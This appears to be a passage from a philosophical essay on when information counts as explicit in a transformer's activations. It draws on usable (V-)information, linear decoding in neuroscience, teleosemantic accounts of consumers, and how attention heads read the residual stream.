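In *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024) divide this by $H(Y)$ to get the share of the uncertainty that a neural response removes, which they call its sensitivity. A sensitivity of 1 means the response determines the answer.

Mutual information assumes a reader with no limits on what it can compute. Poulis and colleagues, for example, trained their truth probes on statements about cities, half of them true. The wording of each statement settles whether it is true, so the text already carries the full bit about the label before Llama processes it. Llama's activations, taken across all positions, can't carry more than that. So in Shannon's sense, nothing the network computes makes a statement's truth more available than it was in the text.

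Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, put the reader into the definition. They start from a class $\mathcal V$ of functions that the reader may use to make its predictions. Each function $f$ in the class takes an input $x$ and gives a probability $f[x](y)$ to each possible answer $y$. It can also predict with no input, which they write as $\varnothing$. The uncertainty that remains for such a reader is the smallest average penalty that any function in the class can reach or approach:

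$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal V} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[x](y)\big], \qquad H_{\mathcal V}(Y) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal V} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[\varnothing](y)\big].$$

The penalty is small when the function gives a high probability to the correct answer. Usable information, or V-information, written $I_{\mathcal V}(X \to Y)$, is the reader's uncertainty without the input, $H_{\mathcal V}(Y)$, minus its uncertainty with the input, $H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X)$.

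Xu and colleagues require that the reader always be able to ignore its input, so $\mathcal V$-information is never negative. If $\mathcal V$, the set of functions the reader can use, contains every possible function, $\mathcal V$-information equals mutual information. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes it as an "observer-relative" generalisation of Shannon's measure.

This is an average over many inputs, but the question about explicitness often concerns a single activation. A pointwise version compares the probability that the best reader assigns to the right answer with the probability that the best reader without input would assign to it. Suppose a statement is as likely to be true as false, and a reader assigns 90% probability to each answer it gives. A right answer scores $\log_2(0.9/0.5)$, or about 0.85 bits, and a wrong one scores $\log_2(0.1/0.5)$, or about −2.32 bits, which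 is worse than if the reader had ignored the activation. If nine in ten answers are right, the average is 0.53 bits.

### Why processing can add usable information

Shannon's measure obeys a rule called the data processing inequality. For any function $t$,

$$I(t(X);Y) \le I(X;Y),$$

so processing can preserve information about $Y$ or lose it, but never add any. The reason is simple. Suppose someone predicts $Y$ from the processed data $t(X)$ by means of a function $f$. Someone else who has only the raw data can first apply $t$ and then $f$, and will make exactly the same predictions. An unlimited reader of $X$ can therefore do anything that a reader of $t(X)$ can do.

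A limited reader may not be able to do this. The function "first $t$, then $f$" may lie outside $\mathcal V$ even though $f$ lies inside it, and then processing by $t$ can raise the usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message whose public key is known. Anyone with unlimited computation could recover the plain text, so the encrypted and plain versions carry the same Shannon information about the sender's plans. But someone who can read ordinary language and can't break codes learns almost nothing from the encrypted version and a good deal from the decrypted one.

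Xu and colleagues write that computation can create usable information, which violates the data processing inequality. According to *Data Checklist* (2024), there is no violation, because processing creates no new information and only makes existing information easier to use. The difference is mostly in wording, since the inequality is a theorem about mutual information and the corresponding rule doesn't hold for usable information.

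In a transformer, the activation at the final full stop, where Poulis and colleagues placed their probes, begins as a code for a full stop and contains no information about Paris. Attention heads then bring in information from earlier words, so even the Shannon information at that position rises from layer to layer. This doesn't violate the inequality, because the "raw data" include the other positions that the heads read. So when a probe at the full stop begins to succeed at the fourth layer, the earlier layers may have moved the information, made it easier to read, or both. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a state can have high mutual information with $Y$ but low usable information if it encodes $Y$ in a highly nonlinear form. We can measure this gap in bits with a variant of the earlier example of two numbers that may or may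 not be equal.

### An example with two bits

Let a state consist of two numbers, $a$ and $b$, each independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. Let $p$ be the proposition that exactly one of them is 1. Then $p$ is true half the time, so its entropy is 1 bit. The state determines whether $p$ is true, so the mutual information between the state and $p$ is also 1 bit. Knowing $a$ alone gives no information about $p$, because $b$ is still equally likely to match $a$ or differ from it.

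Consider first a logistic reader, which has the same form as the linear truth probes. It computes a score $s = w_1 a + w_2 b + c$ and turns it into a probability $\sigma(s)$ that $p$ is true. Its scores for the four possible states are

$$s_{00} = c, \quad s_{10} = w_1 + c, \quad s_{01} = w_2 + c, \quad s_{11} = w_1 + w_2 + c,$$

so $s_{00} + s_{11} = s_{10} + s_{01}$ for any choice of weights. Write $\ell(s) = \log_2(1 + e^{s})$. The reader's penalty is $\ell(s)$ when $p$ is false and $\ell(-s)$ when $p$ is true, and on average

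$$L = \tfrac14\big[\ell(s_{00}) + \ell(s_{11}) + \ell(-s_{10}) + \ell(-s_{01})\big].$$

The four arguments of $\ell$ add up to zero. Since $\ell$ curves upward, the average of its values is at least its value at the average, which is $\ell(0) = 1$. So no choice of weights brings the penalty below 1 bit. Setting all the weights to zero, which means answering "50%" every time, gives a penalty of exactly 1 bit. A reader with no input also gets 1 bit, so the usable information is $1 - 1 = 0$ bits.

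Now give the reader a hidden layer, with a single unit that computes $h = \max(0,\, a + b - 1)$. This is 1 if both numbers are on and 0 otherwise. The reader can then use the score

$$s = 20\,(a + b - 2h - \tfrac12),$$

which is 10 when $p$ is true and −10 when it is false. Its average penalty is about 0.00007 bits, and replacing 20 by larger numbers brings the penalty as close to zero as one likes. So a class of readers with this hidden layer extracts the full bit. The state is the same as before, and $p$ is explicit in it for one kind of reader and not for the other.

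Suppose next that a layer of the network computes the product $ab$ in advance and adds it to the state as a third number.

| $a$ | $b$ | $ab$ | $a + b - 2ab$ | Exactly one on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | No |

The weighted sum $a + b - 2ab$ of the three numbers in the new state is 1 exactly when $p$ is true. A logistic reader of all three can now extract 1 bit, though the Shannon information is still 1 bit. In Kirsh's terms, the layer has done part of the computation once, so later readers no longer have to do it.

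Adding $ab$ helps a reader only if the reader uses it. A logistic reader that gives $ab$ a weight of zero still extracts 0 bits. In a transformer, a component ignores a direction in the residual stream if its matrices send that direction to zero, so what a layer writes into the stream can make $p$ explicit for some later components but not for others.

The layer also has no single number that settles whether $p$ is true, although one weighted sum of its three numbers does. If a reader receives only $ab$, a product of 1 means that $p$ is false, but a product of 0 leaves three possible states, and $p$ is true in two of them. Such a reader gets about 0.31 bits of information about $p$.

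### Explicit as linearly decodable

Neuroscientists often call information explicit in a pattern of neural activity if a linear decoder can extract it. A linear decoder takes a weighted sum of the activity and compares it with a threshold. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018) explain the reason for this convention in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*. In a simple model, a neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and fires if the total is high enough, so if a linear decoder can extract the information, a single neuron that receives enough of the pattern could too. *Cognitive computational neuroscience* (2018) similarly describes linearly decodable information as information that later neurons could plausibly extract in one step. The convention is thus a version of Kirsh's proposal in which the reader may do only as much work as one neuron can.

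The visual system is the standard example. Everything a person can see about an object passes through the retina, so the retina's output carries information about whether the object is a cat or a dog. But no weighted sum of that output separates the patterns for cats from those for dogs. Several stages later, in the inferior temporal cortex, a linear decoder can identify objects. The retina can still be explicit about other properties. *High accuracy decoding of dynamical motion from a large retinal population* (2014) describes a linear decoder that tracks a moving object from the activity of many retinal cells, and concludes that in this sense the retina explicitly represents the object's position.

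The result of the test depends on which inputs it covers. A linear decoder can learn to tell one picture of a cat from one picture of a dog using only responses in the retina, because any two different pictures produce different patterns. Adding more pictures doesn't help much if the decoder is tested on the ones it was trained on, since a decoder with many weights can fit them individually. Kriegeskorte and Douglas recommend training on some cats and dogs and testing on others. The truth probes that mislabelled negated statements failed a test of this kind.

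Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, separate the format of information from its relevance. A linear decoder might easily extract the texture of a maze's walls from a rat's neural activity, even though texture has no bearing on where the food is. Conversely, object identity matters a great deal to the animal, but in the retina it isn't yet in a usable format. A decoder's high score therefore doesn't show that the system needs what the decoder finds.

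### Is a linear reader the right one?

The argument from single neurons depends on how neurons read out information. Ivanova, Schrimpf and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond linear regression*, argue that a linear decoder is a poor model of this. Real readout is probably nonlinear, so a linear decoder may miss information that neurons could use. Real readout is probably also sparse, meaning that a neuron draws on relatively few of the cells in a region. A linear decoder can combine everything the experimenter has recorded, so it may also find information that no neuron could use. Kriegeskorte and Douglas accept part of this and would also allow simple nonlinear decoders, such as one that responds to how close a pattern is to a stored example, because single neurons might be able to implement them.

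Ivanova and colleagues give two cases in which a decoder can use information that the brain itself does not. Recordings made from outside the skull pick up activity from the whole brain at once, but no brain region reads from all of it, so only the experimenter reads such a signal. In the second case, a linear decoder uses scans of the primary visual cortex to work out the orientation of lines a person is viewing. It may do so partly by using large-scale biases in the tissue's layout, which are distinct from the activity that neurons there use to compute orientation.

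Some of these worries are smaller for artificial networks. A researcher can record every number in an activation exactly and knows which components receive it. Sparse wiring isn't much of an issue, because each hidden unit of an MLP block takes a weighted sum over the whole residual stream. If a linear probe can decode a proposition from the stream, a hidden unit with suitable weights could too. These units match a linear decoder more closely than most biological neurons do.

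However, MLP blocks are nonlinear, and as the two-bit example shows, one of a block's many hidden units can be enough to extract something that no linear reader can. The failure of a linear probe therefore doesn't show that a proposition is inexplicit for the next MLP block. Attention heads compare activations at different positions, so a more natural test for them would be a probe with the same structure as an attention head.

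Ivanova and colleagues would replace the division into linear and nonlinear readers with a scale of complexity, and they discuss several ways to measure it. One is to count a reader's adjustable parameters, but this gives a decoder that uses three neurons out of 500 the same score as one that uses all 500. Another is to measure the length of a description of the reader, which favours the simpler decoder but requires choosing a language for the descriptions. A third is to count the examples a reader needs before it performs well. This is practical, but it measures the work of learning to read. Kirsh's measure leaves that work out, including the years that the creature with the powers of 5 in its memory might have taken to learn them.

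### The class of readers and the threshold

Usable information is defined only relative to a chosen class $\mathcal V$, and small differences in the choice can matter. In the two-bit example, the logistic reader extracted nothing. A reader that computes $a + b$ and answers "exactly one" whenever the sum is at least 1 is also linear in a natural sense, and it is right about three of the four states. If it can assign any probabilities to its two answers, it extracts about 0.31 bits. The logistic reader can't do this because the probability it assigns to "exactly one" would have to rise with the sum, and so would be highest in the one state where that answer is wrong. An experimenter who measured accuracy would find that logistic readers can beat chance on this task, even though their usable information is zero.

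We have less choice for a component inside a network than for an outside probe, because the component's design limits what it can compute, but we must still choose between two classes. The wide class contains everything the component could compute with some setting of its weights, and the narrow class contains only what it computes with the weights it has. For example, an MLP block with the right weights could extract $p$ from $a$ and $b$, while the actual block, trained for some other purpose, might not. The wide class is useful for studying what a component of that design could learn to extract. The narrow class seems better for explaining what this network did, although it makes "extractable" mean nearly the same as "extracted".

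A broader class of probes can also make usable information harder to estimate from a limited number of examples. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the estimation error that loosens as the class grows more complex. For simple classes, the bound shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes four times as much data. A very flexible probe may fit chance patterns in its training examples, and its failure on new ones may reflect a shortage of data as much as the format of the activation.

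Even when everybody agrees on the class of readers, they must still set a threshold for how much information a reader has to extract. A reader that is right 90% of the time, and assigns each answer a 90% probability, extracts 0.53 bits about a proposition that is true half the time. If both figures are 99%, it extracts 0.92 bits. Neuroscientists often report that a decoder performs significantly better than chance, which is a very low threshold. Kirsh's constant time limits the work a reader may do, not how much it must extract. Reporting how much information each of a series of increasingly complex readers extracts is more informative and requires no threshold, but it doesn't give a yes or no answer to whether the proposition is explicit.

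The reader's task might supply a less arbitrary threshold. A beaver can benefit from diving whenever it hears a splash, even if only one splash in fifty is a true alarm and each splash carries only a small fraction of a bit of information about danger. So for a consumer in Millikan's sense, "enough" information could mean enough to succeed. A network component would get a threshold this way only if it had something to succeed at.

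## Whether part of a trained network can be a consumer

Every component of a transformer reads something, but a consumer in Millikan's sense must also have a function that it tends to fail to perform when the state it reads doesn't match the world. Beavers have such a function because their ancestors survived by diving when they heard splashes. An attention head has no ancestors and starts as a set of random numbers, which training then changes.

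### Gradient descent as a source of function

Teleosemantic theories leave some room for training. Their defenders usually take a thing's function to be what natural selection "or some other similar process" selected it for, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it. Developers train networks by gradient descent, so the question is whether gradient descent is similar enough. It works on a loss $L$, a number that is high when the network's predictions are bad. At each step a program takes a small random batch of examples, computes how the loss would change with each weight $w$, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

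$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w},$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step.

*Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) counts gradient descent as a form of selection, with the negative of the loss serving as fitness. One objection is that mutations are random, whereas the gradient biases the changes. The paper replies that including biased search in the definition does little harm. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) instead locates the variation in the random initial weights, and treats training as a strong, highly directed kind of selection among them. By contrast, *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) argues that language models arose without anything resembling the perceptual, developmental or evolutionary processes behind biological representation.

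Millikan requires that a thing's past effects explain why things of its kind are still around, so the resemblance need not be close. A head at step 10,000 of training has its weights partly because of how its outputs affected the loss at earlier steps. It inherits them from its earlier self rather than from a parent, but Artiga, in *Teleosemantic Modeling of Cognitive Representations*, argues that this difference is usually not essential. He is writing about neurons, and reasons that a reward makes a strategy more likely in future, whether the same individual or its offspring adopts it.

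Adjusting all parts of a network together against one loss raises no special problem, since animals also live or die as wholes. A gallbladder has the function of storing bile even though, as Artiga notes, it helps only an animal with a working liver and intestine. Gradient descent even adjusts each weight using its own derivative, which measures how the loss would change if that weight alone changed slightly.

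But the derivatives don't always divide the work in a way that lets us assign functions. Suppose two components multiply the same number $x$ by weights $u$ and $v$, and the network adds their outputs to get $(u+v)x$. The correct answer is $x$ and the loss is $\tfrac12(u+v-1)^2x^2$. Then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial v} = (u+v-1)\,x^2,$$

so training always moves both weights by the same amount. If $u$ starts at 1.0 and $v$ at −0.6, they end at 1.3 and −0.3. With the starting values exchanged, the final values are exchanged too. Training explains why the sum is 1, while the random start explains which component does most of the work. The component with weight −0.3 pushes the answer in the wrong direction every time, yet it would be odd to say that it has the function of making the answer worse. The function seems to belong to the pair.

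### What training rewards

A consumer's success must also depend on how the state maps onto the world. In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, argues that this process favours probable continuations whether or not they are true. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone had heard. A model that still completed "the capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw" would fail if its task were to name capitals, but succeed if its task were to predict text.

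Many models then go through a second stage, in which human raters compare answers, a separate network learns to imitate their preferences, and its scores serve as the model's reward. Raters may mark an answer down because it is false. Williams concludes that a model trained in this way can acquire tasks that involve getting the facts right, so the two stages give the whole model different functions. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Coelho Mollo and Millière require a state to carry information about something through a causal connection, and to have a function that comes from a history of selection or learning. They think language models can meet both requirements.

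Others accept the framework and draw a more modest conclusion. According to *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, the states of a pre-trained model represent statistics about which words occur together, and fine-tuning redirects them towards what people believe. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, objects that teleosemantics gained its credibility from cases involving organisms that evolution selected for feeding and fleeing. Language models, he says, are selected for linguistic adequacy and get their connection to the world from the raters.

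The borrowing is real, because an answer that matches a false belief shared by all the raters will earn a reward. But a child who learns geography from a teacher also gets approval for matching the teacher's beliefs, and we don't conclude that the child's thoughts are about the teacher. The objection is even weaker when developers reward a model for code that runs or a proof that a program can check, because the reward then doesn't depend on a rater's beliefs.

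These arguments are about the whole model, but a component's function may concern something outside the model's overall task. Natural selection favors frogs only for leaving offspring, yet the signal from a frog's eye can still be about flies. Williams points out that a purely pre-trained model might need facts about real geography as an intermediate step. To imitate somebody who is bad at geography, it could start from the true capital and then change it. Alternatively, it might rely only on which names tend to appear together.

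Williams suggests an experiment to find out. Researchers would shift the model's activations to fit the real relations between places more closely, then shift them to fit the word statistics more closely, and see which change improves its predictions more. Cases like Australia would distinguish the two explanations, because "Australia" probably appears with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra", the capital. Chen and colleagues (2023) did part of this. They pushed the activations of two pre-trained models away from the coordinates that a probe associated with a city, and the models became worse at naming its country. Williams observes that they scored the answers by truth, although training had rewarded only probable text, and that they didn't test the rival explanation, word statistics.

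If a head barely changes in the second stage of training, it is hard to tell whether that stage gave it a function. Its weights are there because they once helped to predict text. They may have stayed nearly the same because changing them would have raised the new loss. In that case the new objective gave the head a function, much as flight gave one to feathers that had first kept animals warm. But the weights would also have stayed nearly the same if the head had no effect on the new loss, and then the second stage gave it no function. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, notes that successive objectives complicate matters, and avoids the problem by stipulating the task.

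### Networks with no training, or the wrong kind

Philosophers test theories like Millikan's with Swampman, an exact duplicate of an ordinary person who forms by chance in a swamp. Swampman has no evolutionary history, so on a strict reading none of his states represents anything. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), Shea accepts that a new Swampman has no settled contents but allows functions to come from sources other than biological evolution. Presumably Swampman would start to acquire contents as he learned. The forum post *Teleosemantics & Swampman* traces a language model's purposes back through gradient descent to the people who built it and the evolution that produced them, but says the theory need not include this ancestry.

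The heads of an untrained network read activations, but on Millikan's theory they don't have the function of using them. Suppose that the random initial weights of a new network were, by chance, identical to Llama's. Each component would extract exactly what the corresponding component of Llama extracts, because what a component can extract depends on its present structure. But on Millikan's theory none of them would be a consumer, because being a consumer depends on history. A copy of Llama's file is different, because it has its weights as a result of what the original's weights did.

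Editing a model's weights by hand raises a more practical problem. Meng and colleagues changed a model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and they intended the edited block to produce this falsehood. If design confers function, the block performs its function whenever the model answers "Rome".

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) would judge the block by what people use the whole system for. If they deploy a chatbot to answer factual questions, answering them is its "deployment function", and a component has the function of doing whatever contributes to that. The edited block would then be malfunctioning in that chatbot. Hurshman (2024) argued that engineers' intentions can't give functions to the parts of an opaque network, because engineers have no beliefs about what those parts do. The 2026 paper replies that the ancient Romans knew nothing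 of the minerals that form fracture-resistant plates in their marine concrete. The minerals still had the function of forming the plates, because this is how the concrete served its purpose.

The proposal suits many interpretability researchers, who want to know how a component contributes to the model's current use. It would also give functions to the accidental twin of Llama as soon as somebody used it. But it makes function depend on what the network is used for. The edited block malfunctions in the chatbot but works perfectly in a tool for writing a novel in which the tower stands in Rome. If functions determine contents, a state's content could differ between the two products even though the network is the same, which is awkward for a notion that is supposed to explain how the network works.

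### Cao's competent and flexible receivers

Even if training gives heads and layers functions, that may not make them consumers. In 2012 the philosopher Rosa Cao argued that having a function is not enough even for neurons. On her account, a receiver of meaningful signals must be able to obtain rewards from its environment by acting on them, and it must have some flexibility in how it responds. Single neurons do badly on the first condition because a neuron's world, in a passage that Artiga quotes, "consists entirely of more neurons and the supporting cells around them". Groups of neurons have the same trouble, since most activity in sensory areas isn't enough to move a muscle. She concludes that genuine representation of the outside world requires a receiver at the level of the organism.

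Cao accepts that neurons get rewards and, according to Artiga, distinguishes three kinds. A neuron may gain locally, for instance when supporting cells feed it after a burst of activity; it may share in the success of a group; and it may benefit distantly when the animal reproduces and its descendants carry neurons of the same type. During training, an attention head gets something like the second kind, because its weights change according to how well the whole network did, but once training ends it normally gets no reward.

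An attention head is no more competent, in Cao's sense, than a neuron. It takes in activations and can only add to activations. The same is true of a layer, even the last one. A whole model in pre-training is hardly more competent, because the text continues the same way whatever token the model predicts. A model that writes code, runs it and responds to the result closes the loop from input to action, so the competent receiver would be the whole deployed system.

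Heads do better on flexibility. A head's treatment of the state at an earlier position depends on the query from the current one, so it may copy from that state in one context and ignore it in another. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) describes a head that matters a great deal when a model has to work out who received something in a story. In a task about the colours of objects, the same head has a similar but smaller role, and most of its attention goes to the first token of the prompt. With its weights fixed, a head always gives the same output for the same complete input. But Cao's condition is easy to meet here, since she would see some flexibility wherever history could have given a different signal the same role, and training from another random start could easily have done that.

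So the argument largely carries over, and its strength depends on whether receivers need competence. Artiga thinks they don't. He argues that Cao assumes receivers are agents who can affect their own outcomes, whereas the standard theory requires only that they have functions. For example, some neurons compare signals from the two ears, whose relative timing indicates where a sound came from. Neither ear's signal alone is enough to locate the sound horizontally, and the neurons that combine them seem to perform a function for the animal even though none of them moves its head.

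Someone who agrees with Cao can still accept an amended form of the consumer-relative view of explicitness. The deployed system would be the consumer that gives a state its content, and the system's heads and layers would be the readers for which that content is or isn't explicit. One could also look for consumers outside the network. Grindrod (2024) applies Millikan's theory to the words language models output instead of to their internal states, and the natural consumers of words are the people who read them.

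### Butlin's active consumer

Patrick Butlin objects instead that the theory makes it too easy to have a producer and a consumer. In a flintlock pistol, the trigger mechanism has the function of making a spark when somebody pulls the trigger, and the powder has the function of exploding when the spark reaches it. Few people would say that the spark represents the pull of the trigger. Vasopressin is a biological parallel. The brain releases this hormone when the blood is too concentrated, and it makes the kidneys retain water. By Millikan's conditions, vasopressin represents the state of the blood, but saying so adds almost nothing to the explanation that high concentration causes the release, that the release causes water retention, and that the arrangement has this function.

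Some philosophers would exclude such cases by requiring the producer to recognise the same condition through different stimuli, as vision recognises a predator from many angles. Butlin thinks this requirement excludes too much. A bee that smells a familiar flower in the hive may detect the scent with a simple sensor, but she combines the result with her memory of where those flowers grow, and her response changes with experience. He therefore looks for a condition on the consumer, which should be active rather than merely acted upon.

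Butlin rejects two simple versions of the idea. The first requires the consumer to be capable of several responses to the same signal, but a tree whose leaves close in response to a chemical would pass if it also made a blocker that sometimes kept them open. The second requires the consumer to produce the same response to other signals, but kidneys would pass if a second hormone had the same effect as vasopressin. Under the condition Butlin prefers, the smallest mechanism that responds to the signal must be separate from the smallest mechanism that generates at least one behaviour the signal causes, with neither being part of the other. Ants that rush towards the source of an alarm chemical pass, because the system that moves their legs also works when they are doing other things. The kidney probably fails, because what responds to vasopressin is part of what retains the water. Butlin proposes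 that meeting the condition is sufficient for representation, given a producer and a consumer, so something that fails it could still be a representation.

A whole model easily satisfies the condition. Its mechanism for detecting that a statement is false is separate from its mechanism for producing the word "False", because it can also produce that word when a user asks it to repeat it. A single hidden unit in an MLP block looks more like the kidney, since it does only one thing and detecting a pattern is part of that. Attention heads are in between. A state that affects a head through its keys helps determine which positions the head copies from, and the value matrix does the copying regardless of why those positions were selected. That is at least somewhat like the ant. A state that the head merely copies is closer to vasopressin. One could also count keys and values as a single mechanism,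 in which case no head would satisfy the condition.

Butlin finds the same difficulty in the brain. Part of the prefrontal cortex represents how rewarding various outcomes would be, and other circuits use these values to choose an action. He doubts that there are two separate mechanisms if the behaviour is the calculation of what each action is worth, but there plausibly are if it is the movement of the whole animal. Whether a middle layer of a transformer seems passive or active likewise depends on whether we count the layer's own output or the model's answer as the behaviour.

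Artiga is less worried about an excess of representations. Scientists already attribute representations to single spikes, transmitter release, populations of neurons and rhythms across the brain, so a theory that implies there are a great many might be consistent with scientific practice. But this reply doesn't answer Butlin's point about explanation. If a causal description of a head predicts everything the head does, researchers who call it a consumer should explain what the word adds.

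### Where one reader ends and another begins

Peter Godfrey-Smith observed that in a network of neurons the same firing might count as a signal, as the receipt of one, or as the sending of another. Transformers are similar, since each layer reads what earlier layers wrote and writes what later layers read. The same thing can be both a consumer and a producer without difficulty. A bee that follows a dance and finds the nectar may come home and dance, so she consumes one dance and produces another. In a transformer, however, many later layers read the same state. If two of them need different conditions to succeed, Millikan's theory may give that state two contents.

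Another question is which parts make up a reader. Cao asks in *Signaling in the Brain* (2014) whether the functional units of the brain are neurons, synapses or cells that aren't neurons. Artiga thinks research can settle such questions. He describes a dispute over a brain area that seemed to be dedicated to faces. Gauthier and colleagues (1999) trained people to recognise invented objects called Greebles, after which the area no longer showed a significant preference for faces. Defenders of the face area replied that a neighbouring area handles bodies, which Artiga takes to mean that Gauthier's team had drawn the receiver's boundary too widely.

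A transformer's diagram divides it into heads and layers, but the functions that parts acquire in training need not follow those divisions. In the example with $u$ and $v$, two components together had the function. Part of a single component might have it instead, such as the query and key matrices of a head, or a few hundred of the hidden units in an MLP block.

Where we draw a reader's boundary can decide whether a proposition counts as explicit. In the earlier two-bit example, adding one hidden unit made the proposition explicit for a reader that had previously extracted nothing. Layers 13 to 32 of Llama do all the processing after layer 12, so if we treat them as a single reader, it can extract whatever the model later works out from the activations after layer 12. All of that would count as explicit at layer 12 unless we strictly limited the reader's processing. It seems better to draw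 the boundary by function, around the smallest set of parts whose joint effect on the loss explains how they respond to the state, before measuring what they can extract, though this would take a lot of work for most heads and layers.

### Shea's task functions and subpersonal readers

Much of this trouble comes from requiring each consumer to have its own function. In his 2018 book *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea assigns functions to the whole system. A task function is an outcome that the system produces robustly and that some process has stabilised. Williams lists the processes Shea allows: natural selection, a contribution to the system's own persistence, and learning from feedback. An internal state represents something if it correlates or corresponds with that thing and the relation helps to explain how the system performs the task. Shea calls such accounts "equally applicable"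 to deep neural networks.

On this account, a head doesn't have to be competent or active, and researchers can attribute representations without first determining where a consumer begins and ends. But as a result, the account doesn't identify the part of the system for which a content is explicit. It requires that the relation between a state and the world help explain the system's success, and a state could meet that requirement even if most of the network's components couldn't extract anything from it.

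Harding also makes the standard easier to meet by discussing only subpersonal representation, which is representation by parts of a system. Suppose a language model wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it took "waltzes" for a verb. Harding reads the suggestion as a claim about an activation and the layers that process it. A head could therefore be a subpersonal consumer even if Cao is right that only a whole agent can represent the world in her sense. If a proposition is explicit for such a consumer, some part of the model can use it, but showing that the model believes it takes a further argument.

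## Attention heads as readers

An attention head is a reader whether or not it is a consumer in Millikan's sense. It takes activations as input, and its weights determine which differences between activations can affect it. We can therefore work out from the weights alone what kinds of information cannot affect the head.

### How a head reads and writes

Let $x_i$ be the activation at position $i$ as it reaches the head. In symbols, the head's query, key and value there are

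$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i.$$

In Llama-3.1-8B, each of these matrices turns 4,096 numbers into 128. The scores and shares for each position $j$ up to and including the current position $i$ are

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{128}}, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}.$$

Llama also rotates the queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions, so that the score can reflect how far apart two tokens are. The weighted sum of the values is still only 128 numbers long. A fourth matrix turns it back into 4,096 numbers, which the head adds to the residual stream:

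$$o_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j.$$

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) showed that this computation divides into two parts that can be studied separately. The queries and keys determine which positions the head reads from. The values and the output matrix determine what the head copies from those positions and which directions of the stream it writes to.

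A state can affect one of an attention head's projections and not another. In small transformers without MLP blocks, Elhage and colleagues found "induction heads", which continue repeated sequences. If a text contains "Mr Dursley" and later "Mr" again, an induction head at the second "Mr" attends to "Dursley" and makes it more likely as the next token. It finds "Dursley" because an earlier head has written at that position that the previous token was "Mr". The induction head's keys pick up this information, but its values only need to carry "Dursley". So when we say a proposition is explicit for a head, we should also say for which of its projections.

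A head's attention depends only on the differences between positions' scores. Content that adds the same amount to every score doesn't change how much the head attends to each position.

### What a head cannot see

A query consists of 128 numbers, and each is a weighted sum of the 4,096 entries of the activation. The directions $u$ for which $W_Q u = 0$ therefore form a space of at least $4096 - 128 = 3968$ dimensions. For any such $u$,

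$$W_Q(x + u) = W_Q x,$$

so the query is the same however much of $u$ the activation contains. The same count applies to keys and to values. Even if the three matrices read from entirely different directions, they cover at most 384 dimensions between them, which leaves at least 3,712 that the head can't see at all. These are minimum figures. *SVD-Attention* (2026) looks for directions that a head's weights could use to compare positions but that real inputs leave unused.

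Suppose the activation at some position is $r + d$ when a proposition $p$ is true and $r - d$ when it is false, where $r$ is independent of $p$. One head's value matrix responds strongly to the direction $d$, so its value reveals whether $p$ is true. In another head, all three matrices send $d$ to zero, so its query, key and value are the same in both cases. Both heads receive the whole activation, but $p$ is explicit for the first and absent for the second. The logistic reader in the two-bit example had all the information in a format it couldn't use, whereas the second head's 384 numbers carry no information about $p$, so no later processing of them could recover it.

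In real models, a head almost always reads at least a little of a randomly chosen direction. On average, a 128-dimensional subspace of a 4096-dimensional stream captures about 3% of the direction's squared length. "Absent" will therefore often mean too faint to stand out from everything else in the stream. Transformers also rescale each activation before a head reads it, using a factor that depends on all the entries, so a change in a direction the head doesn't read can slightly alter the size of the part it does read.

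A head may also get information about a proposition without reading the direction that a probe found for it. For example, a head that could read only a direction for close association would still get plenty of usable information about which affirmative statements are true.

A proposition can be explicit for one attention head and absent for another in the same layer. Each layer of Llama has 32 heads, whose query matrices have 4,096 rows in total, enough to cover every direction of the residual stream if the rows are linearly independent. A proposition that most heads in a layer cannot read might therefore still be available to the layer as a whole.

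### Channels between heads

Elhage and colleagues described the residual stream as a communication channel, in which heads can easily write to separate subspaces and never interact. To measure whether a later head reads what an earlier one writes, they multiplied the two heads' matrices together. For the later head's keys, the score is

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}\, W_{OV} \rVert}{\lVert W_{QK} \rVert \, \lVert W_{OV} \rVert},$$

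where $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$ belongs to the later head, $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$ belongs to the earlier one, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. If everything the earlier head writes is invisible to the later head's keys, the score is zero. In a two-layer model, the first results showed the induction heads reading from a single earlier head. Elhage and colleagues later found a bug in their software, and the corrected scores showed that two of the induction heads also read from a second one.

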